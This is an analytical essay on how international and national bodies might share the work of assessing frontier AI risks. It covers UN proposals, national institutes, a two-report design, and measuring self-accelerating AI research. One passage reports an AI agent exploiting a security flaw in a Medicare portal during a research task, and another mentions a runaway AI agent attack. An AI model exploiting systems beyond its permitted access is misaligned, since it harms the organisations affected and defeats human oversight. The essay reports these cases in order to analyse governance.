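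National institutes also have good reasons to keep findings secret. In his speech announcing the restored access, Narayan reported that two government pilots had used AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, and that officials were working to fix such weaknesses faster. Publishing a list of them would help attackers. But an institute that does this work may be unable to share much of what it learns about how quickly AI is getting better at hacking, much as the IAEA cannot publish the intelligence it has promised to protect.

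### How much analysis needs access?

Wallsten replies that good strategic analysis doesn't depend on inside information. He is largely right about modelling how states and firms interact, since nobody needs a company's permission to work through Armstrong's race model. Applying a model to the real world can be harder. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, making capabilities public raises the danger only if a small lead is decisive enough. Outsiders may struggle to judge how decisive it is without knowing what the leaders have in reserve.

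Synthesis doesn't need privileged access either, since it uses published research, but it has the same gaps as that research. If companies publish the tests that went well and withhold some that went badly, reviewing more papers won't remove the bias.

Forecasters can rely on measurements by others. The AI Futures Project did not need access to Anthropic to revise its forecasts in November 2026, because it could use a study for which METR had needed that access. Without the study, the forecasters would have had to guess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, or take the company's word for it.

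Measuring the newest models requires access to those that companies have not yet released. Suppose a company keeps its best model private for four months, and the time horizon of its best models doubles every four months. Outsiders who test its latest public model will then find a time horizon half as long as the private model's. This gap matters a good deal to someone trying to tell whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it may not matter for a study of how AI affects schools, since schools can only use released models.

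Wallsten's plan includes a yearly assessment of companies' safety frameworks, which is hard to do from outside the companies. His scholars could compare a company's promises with its public actions, but they would need internal records to know whether the company had ever delayed or changed a model because of its framework.

Explaining incidents requires access to company evidence more than any other task does. Services Australia could confirm that its Medicare portal had a security flaw, but it could not have learned from its own server why an agent sent to research medical spending had exploited it.

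## Ways of dividing the work between national and international bodies

An AI company's own government is usually best able to get evidence from the company, while a body that no single country controls is often better able to persuade everyone else. It is hard for one institution to do both, so researchers and governments have proposed ways to divide the work.

### The proposals of 2023

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

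- a Commission on Frontier AI, where experts would try to agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance with them
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give more countries access to advanced AI
- an AI Safety Project, where leading researchers would work together on making AI safe.

Only the commission would be an analytical institution, and the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report both resemble it.

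Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in the same year. It would certify countries, not companies, as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country oversees civilian AI.
2. It checks each country's laws and enforcement, and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also refuse to sell uncertified countries the chips and other inputs needed for advanced AI.

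The idea draws on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. The organisation would not have to inspect every company, but a country that received a bad report could lose its export markets.

Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed many such proposals in *International AI Institutions* and sorted them into seven models. One model is for building scientific consensus. The other six are for building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, doing joint research and sharing the benefits of AI.

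Combining analysis with one of these other functions can help an analyst get evidence, as the European Commission's powers over AI companies show. But it also gives those being analysed more reason to dispute the findings, and the institution more reason to give in to them.

The World Bank, which lends to governments, also used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. Outside investigators reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's figures in the 2018 ranking so that it stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. At the time, the bank's leaders were asking members to support an increase in its capital, and China was an important member. The bank has since abandoned the ranking. A research institute that did not need China's money would have had less reason to change the figures.

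### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

Joris de Mooij reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call for control of the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The press often mistakenly described the call as a declaration by 22 countries.

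The leaders want companies to give independent evaluators enough access to models to assess them before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

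Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it when it launched.

The proposed institution would do much more than analysis, but it would need analysts to judge when a model has crossed a threshold. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a partnership of UN agencies, aid groups and others, makes similar judgments about hunger. It classifies an area as in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children have acute malnutrition, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease.

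A finding of famine obliges no one to act, but it embarrasses the government concerned. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation the day before the partnership reported famine in five areas of the country. The report came out anyway because Sudan could not veto it. Analysts who decided when AI had crossed a threshold would probably face similar pressure, from companies as well as governments, and would need the same freedom to publish.

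The United States opposes any such arrangement. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States supports international dialogue but not new global governance structures. He also told other countries to legislate for their own people, as Americans will for theirs (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

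These objections are to global rules, but the United States also seems to object to the UN's part in the analysis. It had already voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, even though the panel cannot make rules.

China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. At the Security Council in September 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, invited other countries to join China's initiative on AI governance and criticised powers that seek "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). An organisation in Shanghai would give developing countries an alternative to American technology, but American officials would be at least as reluctant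 to accept its evidence as Chinese officials are to accept an American institute's.

The United States and China have agreed to deal with each other directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

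The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Secretary-General Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework.

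dpa-AFX reports that President Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his own Paris Call for AI Security. He wants agreement with its principles to be a condition of access to markets. This uses the same lever as Trager and colleagues' certificates, but applies it to companies instead of countries.

Supporters of more international cooperation disagree about what kind they want. In late November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian resolution against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The resolution excludes military uses. By comparison, 117 countries approved the UN Panel's members. The Assembly can look for common ground again at a meeting set for 15 December.

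Some campaigners think this diplomacy is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, of the German group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could enforce existing laws now. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI companies and make their executives criminally liable for serious harm. They are right that a country can regulate without waiting for a new institution, but it would still need evidence about foreign models, which may take as long to arrange.

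### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for dividing the analysis itself. Their 2024 paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held that July. They thought no single process could satisfy everyone, for three reasons:

- Covering more subjects attracts more countries, but makes a report slower and gives them more to argue about.
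- Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous, but leaves out the newest evidence, which companies often keep private.
- Involving officials in the drafting makes them likelier to accept the findings, but also lets them weaken the findings, especially on uncertain subjects.

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. Governments would work closely with scientists on a broad UN report, which could take several years. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it addresses. Pouget and colleagues wanted forecasts and scenarios to go in the scientists' report because governments could easily politicise them.

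The yearly report would need a permanent host. Three candidates were rated, with "robustness" meaning the ability to keep operating during disputes among members or funders.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

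The network's rating for robustness now looks too high. Since it was given, the United States has sat out a joint testing exercise and temporarily asked American companies not to share new models with Britain's institute. But the network has kept working, which a more centralised body might not have managed.

Two reports now exist, but they are not quite the ones Pouget and colleagues wanted, because governments do not approve the UN Panel's text. They had warned that a scientist-led UN report could water down the content on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack was hardly watered down, so the warning about content looks wrong so far. It is too early to tell about legitimacy. The Safety Report still depends on Britain, and nobody produces the slow report that governments would help to write.

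Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two reports share some advisers, experts or staff, but warned against entangling them too much. Bengio now leads both, which probably ties them together more closely than Pouget and colleagues intended. If only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led one would be the most viable.

### Five arrangements compared

The table compares their proposal with four other arrangements.

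| Arrangement | Access to company evidence | Speed | Trust abroad | If a major state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global body | Needs companies' consent, or laws in their home countries | Years to set up, then yearly reports and briefs | Broad, but weak in Washington | May lose money, evidence or both |
| Two parallel reports | Published research, and whatever companies volunteer | One yearly, the other every few years | Scientists may prefer one and governments the other | The scientists' report can continue |
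| Network of national institutes | Best for each institute's own companies | Months per exercise | Good among members, weaker elsewhere | The rest continue, without that state's evidence |
| Private institute in a small state | Goodwill or purchase | Weeks or months | Depends on its staff, funders and openness | No membership to lose, though donors or companies may follow their government |
| US–China channel | Potentially excellent, but secret | Days, if both want to talk | Other countries see little | It ends |

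The differences are clearer with a hard question, such as whether AI research has become self-accelerating. Research is self-accelerating when AI helps researchers work faster and their work produces better AI, which speeds up research even more.

Suppose AI does all the research, and does it twice as fast each time it gets twice as good. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress speeds up. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress then slows even though AI is doing research faster than ever, because the amount of work needed grows faster than the speed of research.

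A single measurement, such as METR's study of Anthropic, therefore can't settle the question. An analyst would have to repeat the study as Anthropic's models improved, then separate the effect of better AI from that of more computing power. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so even an estimate of 2.5 times next year might not show that the pace had risen further.

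Asking the researchers how much AI helps them would not be enough either. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

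The work could go to a single global body. The UN Panel could publish a brief on self-acceleration within about three months, but it would mostly be reviewing METR's work. A new body with the power to inspect companies could do its own study, if governments ever created one. The IAEA opened four years after Eisenhower proposed it, and most states did not have to accept its inspections until much later. Most governments would take a new body's findings seriously, but the findings might arrive after events had settled the question. They would also leave out most of the leading developers if American companies did not cooperate.

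**Two parallel reports.** The scientists could cover the question in their next yearly edition, or in a short update within a few weeks, and say how strong they thought the evidence was. Their answer would reach the governments that nominate advisers. The report written with governments would take much longer. If the time horizons of the best models kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times in a five-year cycle. Governments would probably accept the finding more readily after helping to write it, but by then companies would have stopped using the AI systems it covered.

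Governments announced a network of national institutes in Seoul in 2024. They wanted members to share information about models' capabilities and monitor incidents, according to the UK government. The network is well suited to agreeing on a common method. For example, each institute could ask companies in its country to assign some research tasks at random to staff with AI and others to staff without it, then repeat the trial six months later. The first comparison across companies might take a year. Because the institutes would all have used the same method, they could check one another's results. However, China is not a member and would have little reason to accept an American finding about American companies.

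This arrangement would also leave out countries that have no institute. According to Mediafax, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, reported before the Bridgetown summit that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six. At the summit, Guterres called for comparable assessments, common terms and more capacity for countries to test AI in local conditions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). These measures would help countries join such a network, or at least check its work.

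**A private institute in a small state.** METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the best guide to how quickly a private institute could work. An institute in Zurich could do the same study if Anthropic agreed, but an American order like the one in June could shut its staff out. Being based in Switzerland might make the institute's findings a little more acceptable in India or Brazil, though Anthropic would still decide how much of the data it could publish.

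**A US–China channel.** American and Chinese officials could, in principle, ask every leading developer for its records and compare the results. They would probably get an answer before anyone else, but neither side could easily believe the other. The government that was ahead might play down its progress to avoid alarming its rival, and the one behind might exaggerate to seem stronger. In Armstrong's race model, even an honest exchange can make close rivals take more risks. The channel is better suited to handling incidents, because both sides gain from knowing that an attack by a runaway AI agent was not deliberate.

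Private analysts working with a company's permission have come closest to an answer so far, and international bodies can pass the analysts' findings to governments. None of the five arrangements could quickly produce an answer that the American, Chinese and Indian governments would all accept.

### One institution or several?

One argument for a single institution is that it would reduce the burden on AI companies and governments. If ten institutes each spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to study the same question, the company would have to host 110 weeks of visits. Anthropic could reasonably refuse most of them, and it might choose the friendliest. A single institution backed by many governments could ask for better terms. Its work would also be easier for a ministry with two AI specialists to follow.

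Having several institutions also makes forum shopping possible, which means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the result you want. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyrights. They were making little progress at the UN agency responsible, where developing countries had a majority, so they moved the issue to trade negotiations, where they had more bargaining power. With AI analysis, a government could do something similar simply by quoting the report it prefers. A government that opposed regulation could quote Naam on slow progress inside OpenAI, while one that wanted regulation could quote METR on fast progress at Anthropic.

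Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed these arguments in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They thought a central institution could have more political power and make it cheaper for countries to take part, but that it might be slow to set up and adapt. They concluded that a well-designed one could be better than a scattered system, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse. They were writing about governance in general. A bad institution is less dangerous if it only does analysis, because anyone can publish a rival report, but it could still waste the time of the few people who are good at the work.

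The best argument for having several institutions is that they can check each other. Suppose an institution is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If a second, equally good institution independently reaches the same answer, that answer has a 94% chance of being right. The two will disagree 32% of the time, and readers will then know that one of them is wrong. But if the second institution reuses the first one's data and method, their shared answer still has only an 80% chance of being right. The Safety Report and the UN Panel are partly independent of each other, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

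An independent check is most persuasive when it comes from someone who expected a different result. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted some of the existing research on global warming, started a project at Berkeley to recalculate the world's land temperatures. It was partly funded by a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil businessman whose groups had opposed climate policies. Muller's team used far more weather stations than earlier researchers had and found nearly the same warming. Another report from those researchers would have impressed sceptics less, though many rejected Muller's result too.

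Climate modellers have found a way to keep the cross-checks while reducing forum shopping. Since 1995 the World Climate Research Programme, an international body, has organised experiments that modelling centres around the world run on their own models. In one experiment, every centre raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, which doubles it in 70 years, and reports how much its simulated world warms. Because the centres all run the same experiment, an unusual result is easy to spot. When several new models predicted much more warming than the rest a few years ago, researchers compared them with past temperatures, and the IPCC gave the hottest projections less weight. A government could still quote the model it liked best, but anyone could see how much its results differed from the others.

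An international body could define what counts as self-acceleration and which records analysts need to measure it. It could leave the measuring to METR, national institutes and anyone else with access. It would not have to own a model or inspect a company, but it would need someone in China to take part.
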